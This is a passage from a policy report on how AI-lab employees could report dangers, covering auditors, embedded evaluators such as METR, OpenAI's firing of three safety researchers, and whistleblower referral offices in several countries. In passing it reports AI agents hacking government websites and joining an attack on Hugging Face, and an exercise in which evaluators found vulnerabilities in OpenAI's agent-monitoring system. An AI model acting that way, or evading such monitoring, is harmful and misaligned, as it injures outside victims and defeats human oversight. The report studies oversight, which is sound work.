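### Public audit offices

The California State Auditor investigates complaints about state agencies and their employees. People can complain anonymously about waste or incompetence as well as broken laws. The Auditor can demand records and testimony, and publishes reports on cases it substantiates.

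The Auditor can make recommendations to an agency, but it cannot discipline anyone or order the agency to change. The agency must report what it has done about the recommendations within 60 days, and then monthly until it has finished. The Auditor can also send its findings to prosecutors or legislators. This can work reasonably well against an agency that depends on the legislature for its budget.

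If an official at the Office of Emergency Services found that colleagues were leaving developers' incident reports unread, she could report them to the State Auditor. The resulting investigation could show whether the state was meeting its duties under SB 53, but it would not examine the AI models involved in the incidents. An OpenAI engineer could not report her employer this way, because the Auditor has no authority over private AI companies.

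### What AI audit laws would add

Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, so an employee who sees a danger in 2027 will have no auditor to tell under that law. Even once the audits begin, she might have to wait months for the next one. Requiring a company to hire an auditor also doesn't oblige the auditor to warn anyone else, which is why Congress wrote the steps in Section 10A separately.

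Illinois has an unusual protection for employees who talk to auditors. Its general whistleblower law covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation under contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. An audit firm seems to qualify. But the employee would have to accept that her employer would hear about her warning, and a conversation with a junior tester might not count.

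Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a Californian bill, the Attorney General would approve private organisations to certify that AI models met safety standards. A certificate would strengthen a developer's defence if someone sued it over injury or damage. To be approved, each organisation would have to explain how developers would tell it about risks and incidents, and how it would enforce whistleblower protections at the companies it certified.

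Such an organisation could take an employee's report and withdraw the certificate if the report proved right. That is more than most evaluators can do today. But certification would be voluntary, and a developer could choose whichever organisation seemed most lenient. The Attorney General could withdraw approval from an organisation that had lost its independence from the industry, though the loss would probably take a while to become obvious.

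AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. It would also prohibit auditors from preventing their staff from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about the auditor's violations of the bill. Because these provisions concern misconduct by the auditor, they might help a tester whose boss had softened a report to please a client, but they would not help a tester who only thought the client's model was dangerous.

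At the federal level, there is only a voluntary pledge. In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", as The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported. The pledge cannot make an auditor a protected recipient or override a confidentiality agreement, so an employee who relied on it would still need another law to protect her.

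### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of its models' internal design.

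METR can also say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR's access as the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

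Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, so METR can receive warnings from them. This is an improvement on having an evaluator who sees only a finished model through an API. If an employee mentions that managers ignored a worrying test, the METR team may be able to look up the result.

Companies can limit what an employee tells outside evaluators. Anthropic told staff not to share some categories of information with METR, including model architectures, because it considers the risk of leaks too high, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article. That concern is fair, since a rival could copy a design. But a new architecture can itself be dangerous, for example if it hides more of a model's reasoning, and an employee worried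 about that would have to leave out the most useful part of her warning.

Published accounts of the arrangement do not mention any duty for METR to report its findings to a government body. METR's strongest sanction is to publish them. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but this overstates METR's power, because bank inspectors work for agencies that can order a bank to change.

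OpenAI promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

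### What the audited company controls

The law determines which companies need a financial auditor and what the auditor must do, but AI developers mostly make these decisions about their own audits. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation who now works for the evaluator Transluce, criticised this in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). He said the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators instead of asking for more government oversight. He also thought it was unclear what an "embedded" evaluator would be allowed to investigate.

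Payment is the most familiar source of pressure on an auditor. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use significant free access to the companies' models, which is probably less corrupting than a large fee, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill to do its work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's need for good relations with companies influenced the design of its review. Companies had a "silent exit" option, which presumably let them leave without METR announcing it. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. It sent participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

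These compromises may have been sensible, because without them there might have been no review. But they matter to an employee who reports a concern, because an evaluator that needs the company's trust for its next review has a reason to raise her concern politely and privately, and to accept an answer that a regulator might not.

Evaluators sometimes publish findings that companies would dislike. In September, Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. In August, METR and Redwood revealed how many agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Both incidents affected outside victims, though, and it may be harder to publish a warning about an unreleased model that only a few people have seen.

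Confidentiality makes it hard to pass on such warnings even within an evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the developer and any employee who has confided in the researchers, but it also means that few people could notice if a colleague failed to pass on a warning.

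The agreement between the evaluator and the developer is a bigger obstacle. Ganz and Koch write that nondisclosure agreements can stop an evaluator from reporting a catastrophic risk to a regulator, the public, or even the developer's own board. An early version of SB 53 had protections for outside evaluators, but legislators cut them at the last minute.

A researcher at an evaluation organisation might learn from a developer's employee that the company has hidden a dangerous test result. She can raise it with the company and perhaps publish it. If she tells California's Attorney General instead, SB 53 does not protect her. California's general whistleblower law might stop her organisation from firing her for reporting a violation of the law. Neither law would stop the developer from ending the organisation's access, which could deter her more than the risk of being fired.

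The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets might help her a little, but it covers individuals and does not mention organisations, so the developer might have a claim against the evaluation organisation even if it had none against her.

Gitau and colleagues want the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover evaluators. They would extend its ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract, and let evaluators go straight to federal court when a complaint to the Labor Department does not suit their situation. These changes would address retaliation by the developer as well as by the evaluator's own employer. They would not require evaluators to report dangers, whereas accountants have a reporting duty under Section 10A.

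### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang shows how risky it can be for employees to talk to an evaluator. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissal to 1 October 2026. Two of the researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. All three had argued against model designs that would make it harder for people to read a model's written reasoning, which researchers use to detect misbehaviour.

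The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the trouble began with a dispute over what METR could see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had worried that METR would get too little access to investigate properly. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the logs.

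Balesni had meanwhile written a proposal that AI companies avoid the more opaque designs. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

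Security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak. California restricts employers' access to their staff's personal accounts, but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct. About a week later, OpenAI fired the three researchers in separate meetings held at the same time.

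OpenAI maintains that the dismissals were about sensitive information, not safety concerns. It told NPR that all three employees had violated policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason they were dismissed. OpenAI has not published the evidence.

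The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and all three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wang was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

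In an open letter, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had talked to directors and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded auditors and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

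Critics doubted OpenAI's explanation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported. Twenty House Democrats later asked chief executive Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's model pause in place until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin said embedded evaluators could work only if safety researchers had clear lines of trust with both executives and the evaluators (comments collected by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

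OpenAI had already fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

OpenAI had good reason to guard its architectures, which even Anthropic keeps from METR. But the effect of the firings on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang feared that they would not "tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If OpenAI had written down what staff could share with METR and by which channel, the researchers would have known the limits and the company could have explained the firings much more easily.

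### Would the law protect a report to an evaluator?

The three deny making an unauthorised disclosure. But if a Californian employee did give an evaluator confidential evidence of a grave danger without permission, most of the laws that might protect her apply to reports made to other recipients.

| Law | Would it protect her report to the evaluator? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not. A private evaluator is not on the list of recipients. |
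| California's general whistleblower law | Probably not. It covers reports of violations to public bodies and to people in the company with authority over the matter. |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No. It protects communication with the SEC. |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Probably not, unless the evaluator counts as an indirect route to an official. |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Not as a report. It might count as assisting an investigation, if a court applied that term to a private inquiry. |

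Giving an evaluator "employee-like" access, such as a desk and a company laptop, would probably not change these answers, because SB 53 protects reports to certain colleagues and this access does not make an evaluator one of them. METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks, but a report to METR is not a report to the Office.

She might have a better claim based on what she said inside the company. If she was a covered employee and had warned her manager of a catastrophic risk, SB 53 might protect that warning. The dispute would then be over whether the company would have fired her anyway for sharing confidential material. Disappearing messages could hurt both sides, and she could not produce them to show that she had shared nothing secret.

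This may be the most relevant argument for Korbak, who says he raised concerns for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents and believes OpenAI fired him for it. He would still need to connect those concerns to a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, and a general worry about the direction of model design might not be specific enough.

Because the law protects reports to the Attorney General, an employee in this position would be safer sending the evidence there, or to a lawyer who could forward it, before or instead of giving it to an evaluator. However, the evaluator might understand the evidence better and act sooner.

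## Offices that pass reports on but cannot enforce

Some governments run an office whose main job is to receive reports from insiders and pass them to a body that can act on them. Insiders need to contact only that office, and its staff work out which authority is responsible. Offices that do this for frontier AI are too new to judge, so the best evidence comes from older offices in other fields.

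Five such offices, in the United States, Ireland, the Netherlands and South Korea, have records worth comparing. None of them can order an organisation to remove a danger that an insider has reported, but some can do more than pass reports on. The US Office of Special Counsel and the South Korean commission can act against retaliation, and the Dutch House for Whistleblowers can carry out its own investigations.

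### The US Office of Special Counsel

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) is an independent federal agency that takes disclosures from current and former federal employees and from applicants for federal jobs. A scientist at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could tell OSC that her managers had hidden a test result showing that a model was dangerous, but an engineer at OpenAI could not use this channel.

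The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* gives OSC 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a disclosure shows wrongdoing. Wrongdoing includes gross mismanagement and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If OSC finds that likelihood, it must promptly send the information to the head of the agency concerned, usually the agency the whistleblower has accused.

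The agency head must then investigate and send OSC a signed report within 60 days, unless OSC agrees in writing to a longer period. The whistleblower normally gets a copy and has 15 days to comment. OSC considers whether the findings look reasonable, can ask for more, and sends the file to the president and the relevant congressional committees. For a disclosure made on 1 February 2027, OSC would have until 18 March to decide whether to refer it. If OSC referred it on 18 March, the agency would have until 17 May to report.

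OSC can investigate retaliation and take the case to a tribunal. Under the U.S. Code, it can only receive, review and forward the disclosure itself. If an agency head ignores the reporting deadline, OSC can only send the original information to the president and Congress with a note that the agency has failed to report.

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel received a record 2,535 disclosures in fiscal 2025 and referred 23, or 0.9 percent, to agency heads, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, by the American watchdog group POGO, puts the number of referrals at 27 and cites a law firm's analysis that found a "stunning decrease in oversight".

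The number of referrals has not fallen much. OSC made 27 in fiscal 2022, 19 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, while disclosures rose from 928 in 2022 to 2,535 in 2025. Perhaps most of the extra disclosures were weak, or perhaps OSC can manage only about two dozen referrals a year, however many disclosures it receives. Its annual figures don't include its reasons for closing the rest, so outsiders can't tell how many of those were serious warnings.

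From fiscal 2022 to 2025, agencies substantiated, at least in part, 153 of the 233 disclosures with a clear result. That rate, about two-thirds, is high for organisations investigating themselves, although OSC had already picked the strongest cases.

Whistleblowers at the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American mines, disclosed that the agency had falsely listed active mines in US Pacific territories as abandoned and so avoided mandatory inspections. The agency's investigation confirmed this. In 2024, while the investigation was still going on, the Labor Department's inspector general issued an alert to miners. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) has no power to inspect mines, but its referral helped bring the danger to the attention of an office that could warn miners.

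Agencies often miss the 60-day deadline. OSC lists overdue agency reports on a web page, and FEDweek reported that the first list had 39, more than the number of referrals OSC made in any of the last four fiscal years. In those four years, OSC sent 236 agency reports to the president and Congress and made 97 new referrals. If each report covered one referral, more than half of the reports must have covered referrals made before October 2021. OSC's own reviews and the extensions it granted probably account for some of the delay.

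### Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner

Ireland opened its Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner in January 2023 for workers who don't know where to send a report or don't want to give it to their employer. The staff look for the best recipient for each report, starting with Ireland's list of prescribed persons and then considering any other suitable person. They do this without checking whether the evidence supports the claim or whether the sender legally counts as a worker. If they find nobody, the Commissioner, Ger Deering, has to take the case himself.

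The law gives the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner seven calendar days to acknowledge a report and 14 to pass it on. The recipient then has seven calendar days to object that the matter is outside its remit, and the Commissioner has 14 to rule on the objection. He considers most of these limits unrealistic. In 72 cases in 2025, his office extended the 14-day limit for passing on a report, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

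The office received 283 reports in its first year and passed on 267 (Duffy, 2024, *Gaps in legislation impacting work of new Protected Disclosures Commission*). In 2025 it received 411, passed on 383 at least in part, and kept 17. Many were really grievances about managers or complaints from dissatisfied customers, and one person sent 32. Staff also noticed more long reports written with AI tools, which took longer to read and sometimes cited law that didn't exist.

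The Commissioner's role ends once a recipient has accepted a report. He has no authority to check what happens next, and his annual report gives no outcomes for the 383 reports he passed on. Irish public bodies publish their own yearly figures, but tracing a single warning through them would be as hard as in Britain.

More is known about the few cases he keeps. He accepted three related reports in 2023 and found initial evidence of wrongdoing. In 2025 he closed them by referring the matter to two regulators. He has no power to impose a penalty himself, so even a report that nobody else would take can end in another referral.

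### The Dutch House for Whistleblowers

The Dutch Huis voor Klokkenluiders, or House for Whistleblowers, opened in July 2016. Its advisers help people decide where and how to report. A separate department can investigate wrongdoing as a last resort, and it is the only Dutch authority that can investigate retaliation. The House can publish its findings but cannot punish anyone. In 2022 the Dutch parliament agreed to give it supervisory and sanction powers. Those powers were still not in force in March 2026, when its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), came out. By then the minister had put the power to punish retaliation on hold.

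The House had a difficult start. In its first six months, 532 people asked for advice, twice the number expected, according to Security Management's *Huis Klokkenluiders krijgt aanloop*. Its first chairman left in late 2017 amid internal conflict, and the House did not publish an investigation until May 2019. By law it should decide within six weeks whether to investigate and finish any investigation within a year. In the 2023–24 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government acknowledged that cases regularly took longer.

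In 2025 the House received 697 requests for advice, up from 467 the year before, and 93 requests for an investigation, up from 28. It completed 43 assessments of whether to investigate, and none led to an investigation. Some applicants had no working relationship with the organisation they accused. Others had a personal employment dispute, had already received a decision on the same matter, or complained about exempt bodies such as the intelligence services. The House finished one older investigation that year, which found that a ministry's arrangement for seconded staff broke equal-treatment rules.

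The House's advisers probably achieved more than its investigators. They closed 41 cases that they had classed as suspected wrongdoing, and counted about 15 of them (36.5 percent) as at least partly resolved. In another 36.5 percent, they had no further advice to give. These are the House's own counts, and a case could count as partly resolved if the worker got a settlement but the practice she reported did not change.

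Later evaluations don't settle that question. *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), a letter to parliament of 28 August from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, covers the support people receive while reporting, but good support can help a whistleblower through a dismissal without making anyone else safer.

### South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission

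Anyone can report to South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, whether or not they work for the organisation they accuse. It takes reports of corruption in public bodies and of violations that harm the public interest, such as selling unsafe products. A public-interest report must concern a breach of one of several hundred listed laws, so the Commission can do little for someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law.

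As the law stood in 2025, the Commission had 60 days, and up to 30 more if needed, to check a corruption report with the person who sent it and decide whether to refer it to criminal investigators, the state auditor or the ministry that supervises the accused body. Whichever office received it normally had another 60 days to investigate, which it could extend, and had to tell the Commission the result within ten days of finishing. The Commission then told the person who had made the report.

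The Korean Commission can ask for a new investigation if it thinks the body it sent a report to did a poor job. When the accused is a senior official, the Commission files a criminal complaint in its own name and can ask a court to review a refusal to prosecute. Ireland's Commissioner has none of these powers. The Korean Commission must still rely on investigators for the facts, because it cannot compel the accused to answer questions.

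The Commission receives several thousand reports a year and formally refers only a minority. Its figures from the 2010s suggest that investigators confirmed wrongdoing in roughly seven of every ten corruption cases it referred. This rate is close to OSC's and has the same limitation. It shows that the Commission refers strong cases, but it doesn't cover the ones the Commission closed.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

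In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for the system.

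Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send NASA safety reports on a form with their name on a detachable strip. Expert analysts read each report and may call the sender with questions. They then return the strip as proof of filing, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If they spot a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but NASA cannot require the recipient to act.

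FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to penalise anyone, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it may still record it, but it won't impose a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed a report within ten days and meets a few other conditions, including a clean record for the previous five years.

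NASA receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year, far more than the other four offices, so it can find patterns that no single report could reveal. But reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports of one hazard may only mean that more pilots have heard of that hazard. Nobody can count the accidents that the alerts prevented, but the system has lasted half a century, which suggests that airlines, pilots and the FAA all find it useful.

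NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System would work only partly for AI. Its promise to waive penalties matters a lot to people in aviation because many of them are reporting their own mistakes, but it would matter much less to a researcher who is accusing her managers. Removing names also hides a reporter better among tens of thousands of pilots than at a company where only four people have seen a test result. Once NASA has returned the strip that identifies the reporter, no investigator can go back to her for more evidence.

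| Office | Main deadlines | Reports received | Passed on or investigated | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Special Counsel | 45 days to assess; 60 for the agency to reply | 2,535 in fiscal 2025 | 23 referred | Agencies confirmed wrongdoing in 30 cases that year |
| Irish Commissioner | 14 days to pass on | 411 in 2025 | 383 passed on; 17 kept | None given for reports passed on |
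| Dutch House | Six weeks to decide on an investigation; one year to finish | 697 for advice and 93 for investigation in 2025 | None of 43 assessments led to an investigation | About 15 advice cases at least partly resolved |
| South Korean Commission | 60 days to assess; 60 to investigate; both extendable | Several thousand a year | A minority | Wrongdoing in roughly 70 percent of referred corruption cases in the 2010s |
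| NASA | None for acting on an alert | About 100,000 a year | Selected hazards, as alerts | No count of accidents prevented |

Ireland passes on more than 90 percent of its reports, and OSC refers about 1 percent. Ireland's higher rate doesn't make its system more effective, because Irish recipients have to do less with a report. They must make an initial assessment and may then close the file, whereas an American agency must investigate an OSC referral and answer in writing.

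### What a worker gains from referral

The simplest benefit of referral is that reports reach bodies the worker might not have found. Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Authority (HSA), received 96 reports from outsiders in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of Protected Disclosures 2025*. Of these, 33 came directly, and the Commissioner or another prescribed body passed on the other 63. Some of those workers would presumably have found the HSA eventually without a referral.

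Referral can also give the recipient a duty it would not otherwise have. One Irish report accused senior managers at a public body of bullying and of ignoring legal and computer-security risks. The Commissioner sent the bullying allegations to the employment authority and decided to send most of the rest to the chair of the body's audit and risk committee. The chair asked him not to, because the role had no staff or liability insurance. The Commissioner sent it anyway, which gave the chair a legal duty to assess it. The chair might have been free to ignore the worker if she had written to him or her directly.

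An office that cannot impose penalties can sometimes get an organization to comply just by contacting it. An employee of a Dutch school reported that the chemistry classroom didn't follow fire-safety rules, and the school did nothing. It began to follow them after the House for Whistleblowers contacted it. The rules were already clear and the remedy was presumably cheap, so the school had little reason to resist. A frontier developer asked to delay a release worth billions of dollars would have far more reason to resist.

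Confidentiality is easier to promise at one specialised office than across a whole government. Ireland's staff can ask a regulator about its remit without revealing the whistleblower's identity, and a whistleblower in South Korea can file a public-interest report through a lawyer, under the lawyer's name. OSC may not reveal a whistleblower's identity without her consent unless doing so is necessary because of an imminent danger to public health or safety. An AI office with the same exception could name a whistleblower when her warning was most serious.

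A central office also notices when nobody is responsible for a problem. Ireland's Commissioner has repeatedly pointed out that no regulator inspected home-care services, and in December 2025 the government published a bill to register and inspect them. He also raised the lack of inspections at most accommodation centres for asylum seekers, but nothing changed, so it's hard to know how much his advice influenced the home-care bill. Still, an office that keeps receiving AI warnings it has nowhere to send could at least document the gap for legislators.

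### Where a referred report can stall

Even when everyone meets the deadlines, 45 days can pass before the right body begins its initial assessment of a report made to an Irish minister. The report can spend ten days in the minister's office, 14 with the Commissioner, seven with a recipient who objects, and 14 more while the Commissioner finds someone else.

Part of this delay comes from asking generalists to make specialised decisions. Ireland's tax authority received an anonymous report that a company was moving safety marks onto imported products that lacked them. It kept the tax allegations and sent the rest to the Commissioner. He sent it to the national standards authority, which replied that it had no power to investigate or prosecute the offence. He agreed and sent the report to the consumer protection commission. The commission, the fourth office to receive the report, took it on.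 Products that might have been unsafe could have stayed on sale in the meantime.

In another case, a worker told Ireland's health and social care inspectorate about staff behaviour at an accommodation centre. The inspectorate already monitored such centres, but the list of prescribed persons was out of date and did not mention this work. The inspectorate therefore sent the report to the Commissioner, who sent it straight back with the correct legal label. This protected the worker from an argument that she had reported to the wrong place, though an up-to-date list would have made the referral unnecessary.

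Irish bodies objected to 43 transfers in 2025. The Commissioner accepted 14 of the objections and overruled 29. His decision is final, which prevents two regulators from passing a report back and forth. But an unwilling body may still lack the staff or expertise to handle the report, and he cannot check whether it tries. California's whistleblower hotline has a more basic problem with AI warnings, since there may be no competent authority to refer them to.

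A report can also end up with the organisation it accuses. OSC's system is designed to send reports there. Ireland's Commissioner may also do so, after considering whether it would expose the worker to serious punishment or let someone destroy evidence. One woman has asked Ireland's High Court to overturn his decision to send her report to the Department of Defence, because she says a senior official there was involved in the wrongdoing. The department had closed her report as a repeat of an earlier one. The court expected to hear the main case later in 2026.

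The Defence Forces' *Protected Disclosures Annual Report 2025* shows that they received 16 reports through the Commissioner between April and December 2025 and none through their internal channel. Workers who avoided the internal channel may therefore have had their reports sent to the Defence Forces anyway. The law lets a recipient object to a transfer but does not give the worker a right to object.

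One argument for sending a report back to the organisation it accuses is that an agency or AI developer knows its own systems best and can fix a fault faster than any outsider. OSC makes this less dangerous by requiring a signed answer, letting the whistleblower criticise it and publishing the result. Without those conditions, sending a report back would mostly alert the organisation that it has a whistleblower.

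Each time an office passes on a report, more people learn about the whistleblower. Litigation can also expose the whistleblower's identity. In September 2025, in the Department of Defence case, the High Court held that the duty to protect a reporter's identity can give way when justice requires it, although the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and use redactions where it can. The Dutch House does not contact the employer until it has decided to investigate, so the employer may never learn of a request that the House rejects.

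Silence after a transfer is the most avoidable of these problems. Some Irish workers have filed new reports with the Commissioner because the recipient of their first one never acknowledged it or did nothing. He can only explain that his office does not hear appeals. The South Korean Commission must find out the result and tell the reporter, and OSC keeps asking until it has an answer that it can send to Congress. Neither needs the power to fine anyone to do this. A referral-only body can follow a report after passing it on if the law gives it that job and obliges the recipient to reply.

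### Which problems more money would solve

The Dutch House for Whistleblowers aims to contact people within five days, but by the end of the summer of 2025 the wait for advice had grown to six weeks. Staff worked to reduce it, and by December it averaged three weeks. The delay is largely due to limited resources, so more advisers would presumably shorten it further.

Most of the reasons the House gave for rejecting the 43 Dutch requests were legal, such as the lack of a working relationship or of a wider public interest, so more staff would not have turned many of them into investigations. An AI office with a similarly narrow remit would reject warnings at the same stage, however well the government funded it.

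OSC's situation is less clear. Congress gave it $31.6 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, while its caseload grew rapidly. Its previous head, Hampton Dellinger, had warned that it would need more resources if cases kept rising, according to Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has ‘growing staffing concerns’ amid record caseload*. Yet in fiscal 2025 OSC made 97 percent of its decisions on substantial likelihood within 45 days. Its staff of about 123 also handled more than 6,500 new complaints about retaliation and other personnel abuses that year.

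An overworked office can meet its deadlines by reading each report less carefully. If OSC did that, the harm would show up in the disclosures it closed, which the public knows least about. With a larger budget, OSC could hire more people to chase agencies for overdue replies, but an agency head who ignored the deadline would still face only embarrassment.

Ireland's short deadlines are also set by law. For four years, the Commissioner has asked for more flexibility, including the power to extend the time for considering an objection, but the government has not changed the rules. More researchers might help him choose the right recipient sooner, but that recipient would still have at most seven days to object.

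An office can lose its independence even when its funding is stable. The environmental group PEER complained that the Trump administration had removed OSC's leader, along with agency inspectors general who investigate similar cases. From March 2025 OSC's acting head was Jamieson Greer, who was also the president's trade representative. OSC continued to publish reports that criticised federal agencies, but a federal scientist who wanted to accuse a senior appointee would have had reason to wonder whether OSC would press the case. In Slovakia, the government abolished the whistleblower office and created a replacement of its own, but the Constitutional Court provisionally blocked the change.

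## How the prospect of action affects whether insiders report

An employee who expects the office that receives her report to do nothing about it has less reason to risk her career by sending it. An office's powers may therefore affect how many warnings it gets, as well as what it can do about them. There is decent evidence that insiders often doubt anyone will act, but much weaker evidence about how many stay silent for that reason.

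### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what encouraged and discouraged past whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer and the wrongdoing.

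In 12 of 30 cases, the whistleblower had doubted whether anyone would act on a report. Five cases showed no such doubt, and 13 were unclear. The share of whistleblowers with doubts was therefore between 40 percent, if none of the unclear cases involved doubt, and 83 percent, if all of them did. Fear of retaliation was about as common, at 43 to 83 percent.

Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. Some had presumably given up on their managers. But the outside recipients included newspapers and WikiLeaks, which have no enforcement powers, so the shift doesn't show that people were looking for a body that had them. They may have wanted independence or publicity.

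The sample consists of famous people who reported despite their doubts and whose reports had some effect, so it could not include anyone who decided that reporting was pointless. The study therefore shows that doubt is common among people who come forward, but it can't show how many reports doubt prevents. To make up for this, Beri and Baker collected information on colleagues who had stayed silent, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

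The choice of cases may also exaggerate the shift towards reporting to outsiders, since an engineer whose manager quietly fixes the problem is unlikely to become famous. Beri and Baker point out that a 2019 study of British whistleblowers, which did not select for fame, found the same pattern. That is a good reason to believe the shift is real, but not to trust the exact percentages.

Other evidence suggests that people usually report internally first. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had first tried to raise the problem within their organisation, according to a 2021 SEC report cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*. In Transformer's article on AI whistleblowing, the journalist reports that almost all of his sources had tried an official channel without success before they approached the media or legislators. Neither group is a representative sample, either. Journalists, for example,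 rarely meet people for whom the official channel worked.

Timing is another reason to be careful about applying these cases to AI. At least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fast enough for a fraud that lasts three years, the median in their sample, but too slow for a model due for release in a month.

### What staff at AI companies expect

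Ganz and Koch report that every respondent to an AIWI survey of frontier-lab employees was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents or the date of the survey. Their article appeared soon after the European AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, so the answers predate New York's appeal to AI workers and most of California's hiring.

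The number of respondents matters. If ten randomly chosen employees all lacked confidence, up to 26 percent of the workforce could still be confident, by the usual 95 percent standard. With 100 respondents, the upper limit would be about 3 percent. But people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are not a random sample, because those with a bad experience or a worry are probably more likely to take part.

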